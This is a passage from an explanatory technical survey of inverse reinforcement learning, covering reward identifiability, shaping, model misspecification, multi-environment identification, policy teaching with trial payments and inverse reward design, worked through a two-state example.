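If the true reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, the intended policy earns 1 starting from state 1. The demonstrator who stays in state 1 by accident 10% of the time earns about 0.95, so a declared limit of 0.06 is correct. Kim and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards that add up to 1. Among these, the limit rules out a reward of 0.4 for staying in state 1 and 0.6 for staying in state 2, because an agent could earn 0.8 by staying in state 1 and the demonstrator earns only 0.61. The limit still allows rewards of 0.35 and 0.65, because staying in state 1 would earn 0.70 and the demonstrator earns 0.65. But the intended policy is not optimal under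 these rewards, so the designer can't safely pick an arbitrary reward from the allowed set.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and has a low enough declared limit. They also prove that, under any remaining reward, the truly optimal policy falls short by at most the total difference between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and the optimal one, plus the declared limit. In the example, this bound is 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.27, although the actual worst case is below 0.1. With several demonstrators, one can use whichever weighted average of them gives the smallest bound.

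Another of their theorems applies even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by some demonstrator's limit. A bad demonstrator's limit can do this if the designer knows accurately how bad the demonstrator is. The condition is hard to check in practice because it depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown.

Kim and colleagues compare their approach with two common alternatives. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that demonstrators choose better actions more often, so it tends to assign high rewards to whatever they do frequently, including common mistakes. Ranking methods learn from differences in quality between demonstrators, so they cannot learn when all demonstrators are equally good. Kim and colleagues construct cases where each of these methods keeps a fixed error even as their own error bound approaches zero, though these cases do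 not show how common such failures are. Their approach also did better in experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models.

The main weakness is that the designer has to supply the limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward or leave no reward at all, while one that is too high excludes very little. If no reward is left, the designer at least knows that a limit or the model is wrong. If the true reward is excluded but others remain, the designer may see no sign of the error.

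### Random error, bias or a wrong model?

Esfahani and colleagues identify three reasons why no candidate objective might fit the examples: measurement noise, a demonstrator who makes suboptimal choices, and a family of objectives that does not include the true one. They note that an observer can mistake noise for suboptimal choices, and the reverse. The distinction matters because someone predicting a person's behaviour should account for that person's mistakes, while a designer usually wants the agent to avoid them.

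Random error is the easiest to recognize. The designer can ask for repeated demonstrations in the same situation and check whether their average converges to a decision that is optimal under some useful objective. If it does, the designer should average the demonstrations before fitting an objective.

If the average of the examples settles at a point that no useful objective explains, either the examples are systematically biased or the model is wrong. The designer can check for bias by asking whether errors can occur in both directions. They can occur in only one direction when a dial stops at 1, or when a driver can arrive late but never early.

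A wrong model usually produces errors that depend on the situation. In one of Aswani and colleagues' simulations, the agent minimizes 1.5x² − (1 + u)x, but the fitted model is x² − (θ + u)x, with x between 0 and 1 in both. The agent's choice rises by a third of a unit for each unit of u, while the model predicts a rise of half a unit, until x reaches its limit. No value of θ can correct this mismatch. If θ is 0.5, the model's predictions are too low when u is below 0.5 and too high when u is between 0.5 and 2. A designer who sees this pattern needs a different family of objectives, because a better loss function or more data will not remove the errors.

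Sometimes the designer can tell bias from a wrong model only by observing the operator in a new situation. The operator's average of (0.95, 0.9) could be a failed attempt to reach (1, 1) or the setting the operator wants, in which case the reward should have a peak there. The designer can test this by extending the range of both dials to 2. If the operator now chooses settings near (2, 2), the shortfall was a bias. If the operator stays near (0.95, 0.9), the linear reward was wrong.

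A designer who knows what the demonstrator intended should correct the target instead of fitting the errors. For the dials, this means setting the target to (1, 1) and choosing a reward with a good margin, such as equal weights. Fitting is more useful when the demonstrations contain knowledge the designer lacks, such as how experienced truck drivers weigh fuel against road quality. Correcting the target can also remove a useful precaution, since an operator who always stops short of the maximum may be protecting the machine from overheating. The designer should therefore ask about a consistent shortfall before treating it as a mistake.

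## What behaviour reveals about the reward behind it

Suppose the examples contain no noise. An observer watches an agent in the two-state example for as long as they like, and the agent never makes a mistake. It moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, and whenever someone puts it back in state 1, it moves again. The observer knows the discount factor (0.5) and where each action leads. Identifiability is the question of whether such data determine the agent's rewards and, if not uniquely, which changes to the rewards would leave the data the same.

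The observer cannot rule out the zero reward, or any positive multiple of a reward that fits. The observer also cannot tell whether an agent that goes from one place to another likes its destination or dislikes the place it left, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. In the two-state example, the agent might get 1 for each step spent in state 2, or lose 1 for each step spent in state 1. These rewards differ only by a constant, which the agent's actions cannot affect.

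Adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from state s to state s′. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it goes to s′ and loses Φ(s′) at the next step, where discounting makes the two amounts equal. Everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same.

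The vector (a, b, c, d) lists the rewards for staying in state 1, leaving state 1, staying in state 2 and leaving state 2. Setting Φ to −2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 adds (1, 2, 0, −1) to this vector. Setting Φ to 0 in state 1 and −2 in state 2 adds (0, −1, 1, 2). Neither change affects whether the rewards satisfy the two inequalities that make the target policy optimal, b + c ≥ 2a and 3c ≥ 2d + b.

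The observer therefore has four unknown rewards and no information about two directions in which they can vary. The behaviour constrains only the two value gaps, (b + c)/2 − a in state 1 and (3c − b)/2 − d in state 2. It shows that neither gap is negative, but not how large they are.

Even when two rewards explain the same behaviour, the sizes of their gaps can change which mistake is worse. The rewards (1, 0, 3, 0) have gaps of 0.5 and 4.5, while (0, 0, 1, 1) has a gap of 0.5 in both states. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays there forever earns 1 less than the target policy under either reward. If it goes back and forth instead, it earns 3 less under (1, 0, 3, 0) but only 0.33 less under (0, 0, 1, 1). In an MDP with 20 states and 3 actions, the 60 unknown rewards would leave the observer with 20 directions of shaping and 40 gaps of unknown size.

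### Why watching for longer does not help

Suppose the permitted region is a bounded polyhedron and the cost vector of a linear objective is drawn from any probability distribution with a density. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the forward problem then has a unique optimal decision, which is a vertex, or corner, of the region. Two corners can tie only if the cost vector is perpendicular to the line between them. There are finitely many pairs of corners, and the set of vectors perpendicular to any one line has zero volume, so the probability of a tie is zero.

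At a corner, the normals of the active constraints span the whole space, so the cone of compatible costs has full dimension. The cone depends only on the corner, so seeing the same decision again cannot shrink it. In the feed problem, a hundred orders of 2 sacks of grain and 1 of beans leave the same range of possible prices as a single order. An order of 3 sacks of grain and half a sack of beans would determine the price ratio exactly, but a farmer facing randomly drawn prices will almost never have a reason to place it.

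The result carries over to MDPs, where the permitted region is the set of occupancy measures and its corners correspond to the deterministic policies. The shaping directions are the normals of the states' balance equations. Each equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities that are always active, so the cone contains both its normal and the negative of that normal.

### What normalization fixes

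Ahmadi and colleagues normalize objectives by requiring either that the cost vector have length 1 or that the costs be non-negative and add up to 1. Either rule excludes the zero objective and fixes the scale, but does little else to narrow down the objective. For example, if the feed prices must add up to 1, the price of grain can still be anything from 0.33 to 0.75.

Requiring non-negative costs occasionally leaves a single answer. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which the compatible cone runs from (1, 0) to (1, −1), so (1, 0) is its only non-negative direction. The sign assumption selects that answer from the cone, so the answer is wrong if a true cost is negative.

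In an MDP, these rules still allow rewards that make every policy optimal. For example, a reward of 0.25 for each of the four actions is non-negative and adds up to 1. Removing this ambiguity requires fixing the shaping potential as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this with a normalization that selects one reward from each family related by shaping.

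*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a similar step to compare rewards. It takes the shortest reward vector in each family, scales it to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. This halved distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if one reward is the negative of the other. By this measure, (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are 0.47 apart, and two rewards that both make the target policy optimal can be up to 0.78 apart. Normalizing the rewards makes it possible to measure how much they disagree, but the observer still cannot tell which reward is the agent's.

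### Curved objectives

With a strictly convex objective, the best decision can shift gradually as the weights change, so its exact position helps identify the weights. Suppose a firm builds a depot where it minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances to customers at (2, 0) and (2, 3), but a river prevents it from building east of x₁ = 1. If it builds at (1, 1), the depot's x₂ coordinate is a third of the way from the first customer's to the second's, so the first customer must have twice the weight of the second.

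Ahmadi and colleagues give a rank condition for cases like this, where the decision lies on one smooth boundary and crossing it would improve the objective. The weights are unique, up to scale, if and only if the gradients of the component functions at the decision are linearly independent. For the depot, the gradients point along (−1, 1) and (−1, −2), so the condition holds. It would fail with a third customer, because three vectors in a plane are never linearly independent.

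Here too, an optimum at a corner may not determine the customers' relative weights. If a road also prevents the firm from building south of x₂ = 1, the depot at (1, 1) shows only that the first customer has *at least* twice the weight of the second.

### Agents whose mistakes are informative

An entropy-regularized agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), so an observer can infer the differences in Q between actions from how often the agent takes each one. If λ = 1 and the agent moves out of state 1 62% of the time, moving must be worth log(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 more to it than staying. A perfect optimizer would always move, so the observer would learn only that moving is worth at least as much as staying.

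In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch count how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, and changing them is potential shaping. The zero reward no longer explains every policy. The observer can also determine the reward's scale, but only if λ is known, because doubling both λ and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged.

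Substantial ambiguity remains. Suppose the same agent stays in state 2 80% of the time when it is there. The rewards (−0.97, −0.48, −0.22, −1.61) and (0.03, −1.48, 2.78, 3.39) both explain its choices. Moving out of state 1 has a higher immediate reward than staying under the first set, but a reward 1.51 lower under the second, where the agent moves to get the rewards available in state 2. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of IRL. They observe that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator, which amounts to choosing the first explanation.

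A deadline can remove this ambiguity. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers entropy-regularized agents that act for a fixed number of steps under a reward that does not change over time. In the two-state example, the agent's last choice depends only on immediate rewards, so its probabilities reveal a − b and c − d. One step earlier, its choice also depends on which state is better for making the last decision. This reveals how the rewards in the two states compare, so the two decisions together determine all four rewards up to a constant.

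Kim, Shiragur and colleagues prove a general theorem for deterministic environments in which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. If the horizon is long enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single action that keeps the agent in the same state is enough to make such an environment aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

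Without aperiodicity, some rewards never influence a choice. If there are two states and every action leads to the other one, all runs from the same start visit the states in the same order, so a bonus for being in state 2 doesn't change what the agent does. The bonus also has no effect if the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extended the positive result to random environments in which actions differ enough in how they affect where the agent spends its time.

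### Which ambiguities matter

An observer may not need to identify the reward exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of data leaves with how much is acceptable for each use of the reward. Ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in the intended use. The table applies the paper's results to rewards that depend only on the state and action, with unlimited data and an environment that stays the same.

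| Data | What it leaves open | Enough to find an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Shaping and the sizes of the gaps | Yes | No |
| Action probabilities of an entropy-regularized agent | Shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Sometimes the relative sizes of rewards | Not always | Not always |

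The comparisons come from a person who looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. They reveal more about the reward if the person sometimes errs. Skalse and colleagues assume that errors are more frequent when the two stretches are closer in value, so the error rate shows how far apart they are. Comparisons from someone who never errs show only the order. Knowing that an outcome worth x is better than one worth 1 does not tell us whether a 50% chance of x is better than a certain 1, and the optimal policy in a random environment may depend on that.

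This advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to measure it. Action probabilities also take time to measure, because an agent seldom takes actions much worse than the best one.

Most of the ambiguity about the reward is therefore harmless to an engineer who wants an optimal policy in the same environment. It matters more if the learning algorithm may not reach the optimum.

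### More data and simpler rewards

When the reward is identifiable, more demonstrations bring the observer closer to it. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study entropy-regularized agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the error itself. In deterministic environments where the model of the demonstrator is correct, no method can beat this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

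The theorem assumes that every change in the weights would change the agent's behaviour. If some changes don't, the guarantee applies only to the part of the weights that behaviour depends on. The error measure also gives little importance to weights that barely affect behaviour, so an estimate can have a low error even when such a weight is far from its true value.

Another way to get a single answer is to assume that the true reward is simple. Shehab and colleagues do this for rewards that can change at every time step, where the ambiguity is worse because each step has its own set of free state values. To find a reward that changes as rarely as possible, their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending the period that one constant reward can explain as far as it can before starting another. They prove that this finds a reward with the fewest possible changes in polynomial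 time. They also look for rewards built from the fewest features, a harder problem that they solve approximately with a convex relaxation.

Simplicity is a reasonable guide if the observer has independent reasons to expect it, for example if a worker's priorities change only between shifts. Without such reasons, the method still returns the simplest explanation, which may be wrong.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

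To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer has to assume how the agent's choices depend on its reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in this assumption still let the observer infer a reward with the right optimal policies or, more strictly, the right ranking of all policies.

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal can be misled by any departure from optimality. The Boltzmann model, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(βQ) for the ordinary Q-function, tolerates more error. It leads to the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. It leads to the right ranking of policies only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, although the observer may be wrong about β.

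Suppose a demonstrator with rewards (1, 0, 3, 0) takes the right action 70% of the time in both states, regardless of how much better it is than the other action. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers a value gap between the actions of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in each state, although the true gaps are 0.5 and 4.5. The inferred reward has the right optimal policy, but it makes staying in state 1 for ever worse than going back and forth between the states, although staying is better under the true reward.

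None of the standard models can guarantee a good answer if the discount factor is wrong. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that the error can be large however close the assumed factor is to the true one, although in 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct factor would lead to nearly correct policies. In the two-state example, suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.49. The rewards (1, 490, −507, −1000) explain the behaviour perfectly at 0.49, because they are a shaped version of (1, 0, 3, 0). At 0.5, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the optimal policy is to stay in state 1 and leave state 2, which is the opposite of what the demonstrator did.

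Few observers would choose such an extreme reward when (1, 0, 3, 0) also fits. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the permitted rewards might avoid some of these failures, if the true reward is still permitted. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that large errors are typical. Its premise is realistic, however, because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

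Similar results hold for small errors in the transition probabilities and in the observed policy. Errors in the policy matter because, when the incentives are weak, the agent chooses nearly at random under both a reward and its negative. Fixing the length of the reward vector does not prevent this, since shaping can account for nearly all of its length. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a wide class of models is vulnerable to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

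People may also not discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the reward then remains ambiguous up to a different form of shaping, which depends on how the agent plans. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that the observer cannot learn the model and the reward together from a single data set by looking for the simplest combination.

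### The designer's advantage

The reward (1, 490, −507, −1000) is misleading as a description of what the demonstrator wants. An engineer who infers it with a discount factor of 0.49 can still use it to train an agent with the same factor in the same environment, because that agent moves to state 2 and stays there, as the demonstrator did.

A designer can also use the ambiguity, choosing the shaping to speed up learning and the gaps to guard against errors. But someone trying to discover a perfect optimizer's reward cannot resolve the ambiguity, however long they watch.

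## Narrowing the possibilities with new environments and trial incentives

As the example with a third state showed, rewards that induce the same behaviour in one environment can induce different behaviour in another. This can happen even when the rewards have identical value gaps.

The two-state example can use a plain reward, (1, 0, 3, 0), or a shaped one, (1, −5, 8, 10). The numbers are again the rewards for staying in state 1, leaving it, staying in state 2 and leaving it. Both rewards make the agent move to state 2 and stay there, with the same value gaps of 0.5 in state 1 and 4.5 in state 2. The table gives the agent's long-run reward from state 1 when the transition probabilities change so that an attempt to leave state 1 succeeds only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent there.

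| Reward | Stay in state 1 for ever | Target policy, moves always succeed | Target policy, moves succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Shaped (1, −5, 8, 10) | 2 | 3 | 1.56 |

The agent keeps trying to leave under the plain reward but stays in state 1 under the shaped reward, where each attempt subtracts 5 that the agent recovers only if it arrives. The target stays optimal under the plain reward if at least 50% of attempts succeed, but under the shaped reward only if about 86% do. The margins in the original environment did not show this difference.

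### Why the shaped reward fails

The shaped reward is the plain one plus potential shaping, with a potential of 0 in state 1 and −10 in state 2. Going from state 1 to state 2 therefore adds 0.5 × (−10) − 0 = −5. The failure occurs because this amount is stored by state and action, so the agent loses 5 even when the move fails. If the software computed the shaping from the state the agent actually reached, a failed attempt would add 0 and the average amount added would be −4. Trying to leave would then be worth 0.33 more than staying, as with the plain reward.

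*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains that shaping learned as a function of state and action depends on the transitions in the training environment, so it may alter the optimal policy when the transitions change. The paper calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. If the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it also depends only on the state. When the training environment also meets a certain condition, learning a state-only reward is enough to make it disentangled.

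A state-only reward works well in the two-state example, because an agent that gets 1 for each step in state 2 and 0 in state 1 tries to leave state 1 however rarely it succeeds. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the behaviour of an entropy-regularized agent can also determine a state-only reward up to a constant, if constant shaping is the only shaping that changes the reward by the same amount for every action in a state. The example meets this condition because staying and moving lead to different states. But a state-only reward cannot represent the fact that one action uses more fuel than another.

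A reward can also preserve old behaviour too rigidly when the environment changes. The shaped reward (−0.5, 0, 0, −4.5), which made learning easy earlier, makes the agent try to leave state 1 even if only 30% of attempts succeed, although the plain reward would then favour staying. Fu and colleagues warn that such rewards simply encourage the agent to copy the old policy. This is a failure if the designer wants the agent to find the best way to pursue the same goal in the new environment, but not if the designer wants the same actions.

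### Combining several environments

A designer who wants the target policy in both versions of the example can combine their constraints, as Abel and colleagues do. The 80% environment adds the conditions

b + 0.8c ≥ 1.8a,
2.8c ≥ 1.8d + b,

where a, b, c and d are the four rewards in the usual order. The plain reward satisfies both conditions, while the shaped reward fails the first, since 1.4 is less than 1.8.

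An observer can use the same conditions to learn about an agent. By watching a perfect optimizer in the 80% environment, the observer can tell the plain reward from the shaped one, although many other rewards still fit. An observer who can adjust the success rate learns more, because an agent with the plain reward changes its behaviour when the rate passes 50%, and at that point the inequality becomes an equation, b + 0.5c = 1.5a.

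*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers two entropy-regularized experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert's action probabilities determine the reward except for one unknown value per state. Equating the two formulas for the reward gives one equation for each state-action pair, with 2|S| unknowns in total, where |S| is the number of states. The coefficients come from the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ for each action, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors and T₁ and T₂ contain the transition probabilities. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined.

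The two versions of the example pass this test, which requires a rank of 3. A reward change that is undetectable in both environments must amount to shaping in each. The two "stay" actions work the same way in both environments, so the potentials for the two environments must be equal. The attempt to leave state 1 works differently, so the change to its reward can be the same in both environments only if the potential is the same in states 1 and 2. The only undetectable change is therefore a constant.

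Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 sets of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it held every time. It also held on a 100-square grid where the experts moved at random 20% and 40% of the time. Changing only the discount factor worked on that grid too. But when transition probabilities are estimated, small errors can change the rank, so they also give a stricter test that allows for a known amount of error. Almost identical environments should cause the same practical difficulty. A success rate of 99% passes the exact test, as 80% does, but it changes the agent's choices so little that measuring the difference would take far more data.

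Sometimes no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does, the agent's behaviour cannot reveal a bonus for sunny days. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the weather in the new environment either.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when the reward is known well enough to find the optimal policy in a particular new environment. Every reward that fits the observed experts gives the optimal policy there if and only if watching another expert in that environment would add no information about the reward. This is also a rank condition, and they tested it on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. After four experts, each with a different distribution of wind directions, further experts added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong,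 but it produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced.

In another test, a firm chose how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. Two versions with different volatility could not identify the reward, because the matrix had rank 552 and the condition required a rank of 799. They were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour when volatility was 15 times higher than in the more volatile version. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, the same two versions determined the weights exactly.

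### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can choose the environments needs far fewer of them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) suppose that a person has an unknown reward for each state, between −1 and 1, and that each task adds a known reward to it. One reference state has a reward of 0. In every other state, the person can either stay or move permanently to the reference state. If the person leaves a state, its unknown reward and task reward must sum to at most 0. The observer then chooses the next task reward so that the person's response halves the remaining range of possible values for the unknown reward.

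Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so ten demonstrations determine all the rewards to within about 0.001, however many states there are. A slightly more complicated version changes only the environment and adds no rewards.

If someone else picks the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward, since the same task could come up every day. But in that case it does not need to, because it can repeat what the person did. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks where the learner's policy falls short by more than ε. After each mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour and the learner discards about half of an ellipsoid that contains the possible rewards. With d unknown rewards, the learner makes at most

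2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For ten rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065. No algorithm can avoid a number that grows in proportion to d in the worst case, so choosing the tasks is a real advantage.

In the intermediate case, where the learner can choose the added rewards but not the environment, it can identify the person's reward only if different policies lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits.

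Most engineers have limited freedom to experiment. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Its method first collects demonstrations in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

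The measure of success is the largest loss, under the expert's true reward, when an agent uses the learned reward in any of the available environments. After the initial phase, this loss falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, and the rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In environments outside this set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The theory assumes an entropy-regularized expert, known features and a known level of randomness, although an error in the assumed level adds only a loss proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

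An agent's environment can include another agent. Suppose rangers divide their time equally between the north and south of a park. A poacher's choices then show how attractive each area is on average, but not how much the poacher fears meeting a patrol in each, so the rangers can't predict how the poacher will respond if they all move north. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games, the responses to one fixed strategy are not enough to choose a good new strategy, even with unlimited data.

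Their remedy is for the leader (here, the rangers) to vary its strategy in the ways that reveal most about the follower's reward. The leader's expected loss then falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observations, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that received samples of equilibrium behaviour. The guarantee covers single-move games and requires an initial exploration phase, which can be very long if the follower's rewards are large. The method can run with a shorter phase, but without the guarantee.

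More observations in one environment can also be redundant. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies controllers that plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. The dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, so the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. If the state is a single number, the controller's actions in two different states determine its whole policy. Later observations add no information, even if several costs still fit the behaviour.

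More generally, a new observation adds nothing if its state lies in the affine hull of the earlier ones (the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains them), because every cost that fits the data already predicts the right action there. Outside the hull, the possible error grows with distance from it. These guarantees apply only while the controller plans as far ahead as it did in the observations.

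In a numerical test, Jin and colleagues inferred a cost from eight actions of a controller that planned 10 steps ahead, then used it to predict the actions of a controller that planned only 2 steps ahead. The mean error was 0.38, compared with 1.86 for a policy fitted directly to the actions. The inferred cost was not exactly right, so this is evidence that an imperfect objective can carry over to a shorter planning horizon better than a copied policy, though the test covered only one two-dimensional system.

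### Trial incentives

In policy teaching, an interested party adds payments to an agent's own reward. The linear programme for finding the payments needs that reward as an input, but a teacher seldom knows exactly what a pupil values. Zhang and Parkes therefore use the payments themselves as experiments:

1. Observe the agent's policy without payments, and keep every bounded reward that explains it.
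2. Guess one of these rewards, and find affordable payments that would make the target policy strictly optimal if the guess were right.
3. Offer the payments and observe the agent's new policy.
4. If it is the target, stop. Otherwise, keep only the rewards that, with the payments added, explain the new policy, and return to step 2.

If no remaining reward allows an affordable solution, the procedure reports failure.

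Suppose the agent's own rewards are (4, 0, 3, 0) and the party can pay a bonus for each step in state 2. The necessary bonus is 2a − b − c = 5, which the party does not know. It offers 2, then 4, and the agent stays in state 1 both times. It then offers 6, and the agent moves. The party now knows that the necessary bonus is between 4 and 6, though it has not learned a, b or c separately and has no reason to.

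Scale matters here because the party adds to the agent's reward instead of replacing it. An agent with rewards of (40, 0, 30, 0) behaves the same without a bonus but needs a bonus of 50 to change its behaviour. In imitation, an engineer supplies the whole reward, so its scale makes no difference to a perfect optimizer. The agent's response to a known bonus reveals the scale of its reward, because the bonus serves as a unit of measurement.

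The number of rounds depends on how the party guesses. If it always guesses the centroid of the remaining set, each failure removes at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the set's volume. This follows from a geometric result that any cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least that share on each side. The number of rounds is then at most

|S| log(R_max/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/e)), with δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ),

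where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and ε is the margin required for the target. With 100 states, R_max = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 rounds.

Finding the exact centroid is computationally hard, but the average of enough random points from the set gives a similar guarantee with high probability. In practice, Zhang and Parkes suggest using a linear programme to choose a guess far from the edges of the remaining set and payments that give the target a wide margin. A failed offer then rules out many rewards near the guess. In simulations of an advertiser seeking a particular arrangement of links on a website, this method took about 10 rounds on average for up to 100 states, so the worst-case bound seems very pessimistic for such problems.

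When the party has no fixed target and wants the most valuable policy it can afford, the search continues after a success because a better policy may be possible. Zhang and Parkes keep the best result so far and consider only rewards under which some affordable payment would improve on it by a set amount. They tested this on simulated parents who wanted a child to walk home from school without stopping at the park. The best guessing method needed fewer than 7 rounds on average for every problem size up to 16 states. Computation time was the tighter limit, since a single payment problem took about 20 seconds to solve with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20.

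The simulated agents had fixed rewards, planned perfectly and treated each offer as if it were the last. An agent that expects better offers might ignore small prizes on purpose, and the party would then wrongly rule out the agent's true reward. Zhang and Parkes say that a simple teaching rule can still work if such an agent is patient enough, but the procedure above does not account for this behaviour.

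Besides offering payments, the party could probe by opening a door, removing an action or changing a transition probability, and use the response in the same way. The convergence argument still applies if the changes have predictable effects and the set of states stays the same.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers usually check a reward in a few environments before using it elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

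In one example, a robot has to reach a target by crossing dirt and avoiding grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training map contains none. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the designer's reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the intended reward. In symbols, the probability of writing weights w̃ when the intended weights are w* is proportional to

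exp(β × expected w*·φ),

where φ lists the features of the path that the robot takes in training under w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at the task. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. An exact calculation would have to consider every reward the designer might have written and solve a planning problem for each. One approximation considers only a random sample of these rewards. Another pretends that the designer gave β demonstrations of the robot's training behaviour, and applies ordinary IRL.

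The robot then draws a set of candidate rewards from this distribution and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. Rewards have no natural zero, so the robot needs a reference point for comparing candidates. In preliminary tests, the average features of the training behaviour worked best as the reference point. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more reliable than taking it once for the whole path.

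In simulations, 5% of the test map was lava. The cautious robot entered it less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements. It also avoided squares where one sensor's readings matched the target and another's matched grass. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target. No human designers took part, so the tests provide little evidence of whether real design errors fit the model.

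Caution can also make an agent miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The two-state example has the same problem if moves succeed 80% of the time and the plain and shaped rewards are both candidates. Trying to leave state 1 earns 2.67 or 1.56, depending on the reward, while staying earns 2 under either. The cautious agent therefore stays, although the designer wanted it to leave.

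Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be more useful than caution alone. Some later methods gather the missing information. For instance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct a written reward by asking people to compare trajectories, and Villin and colleagues choose the environment where the next demonstration would be most informative.

### Testing a designed reward

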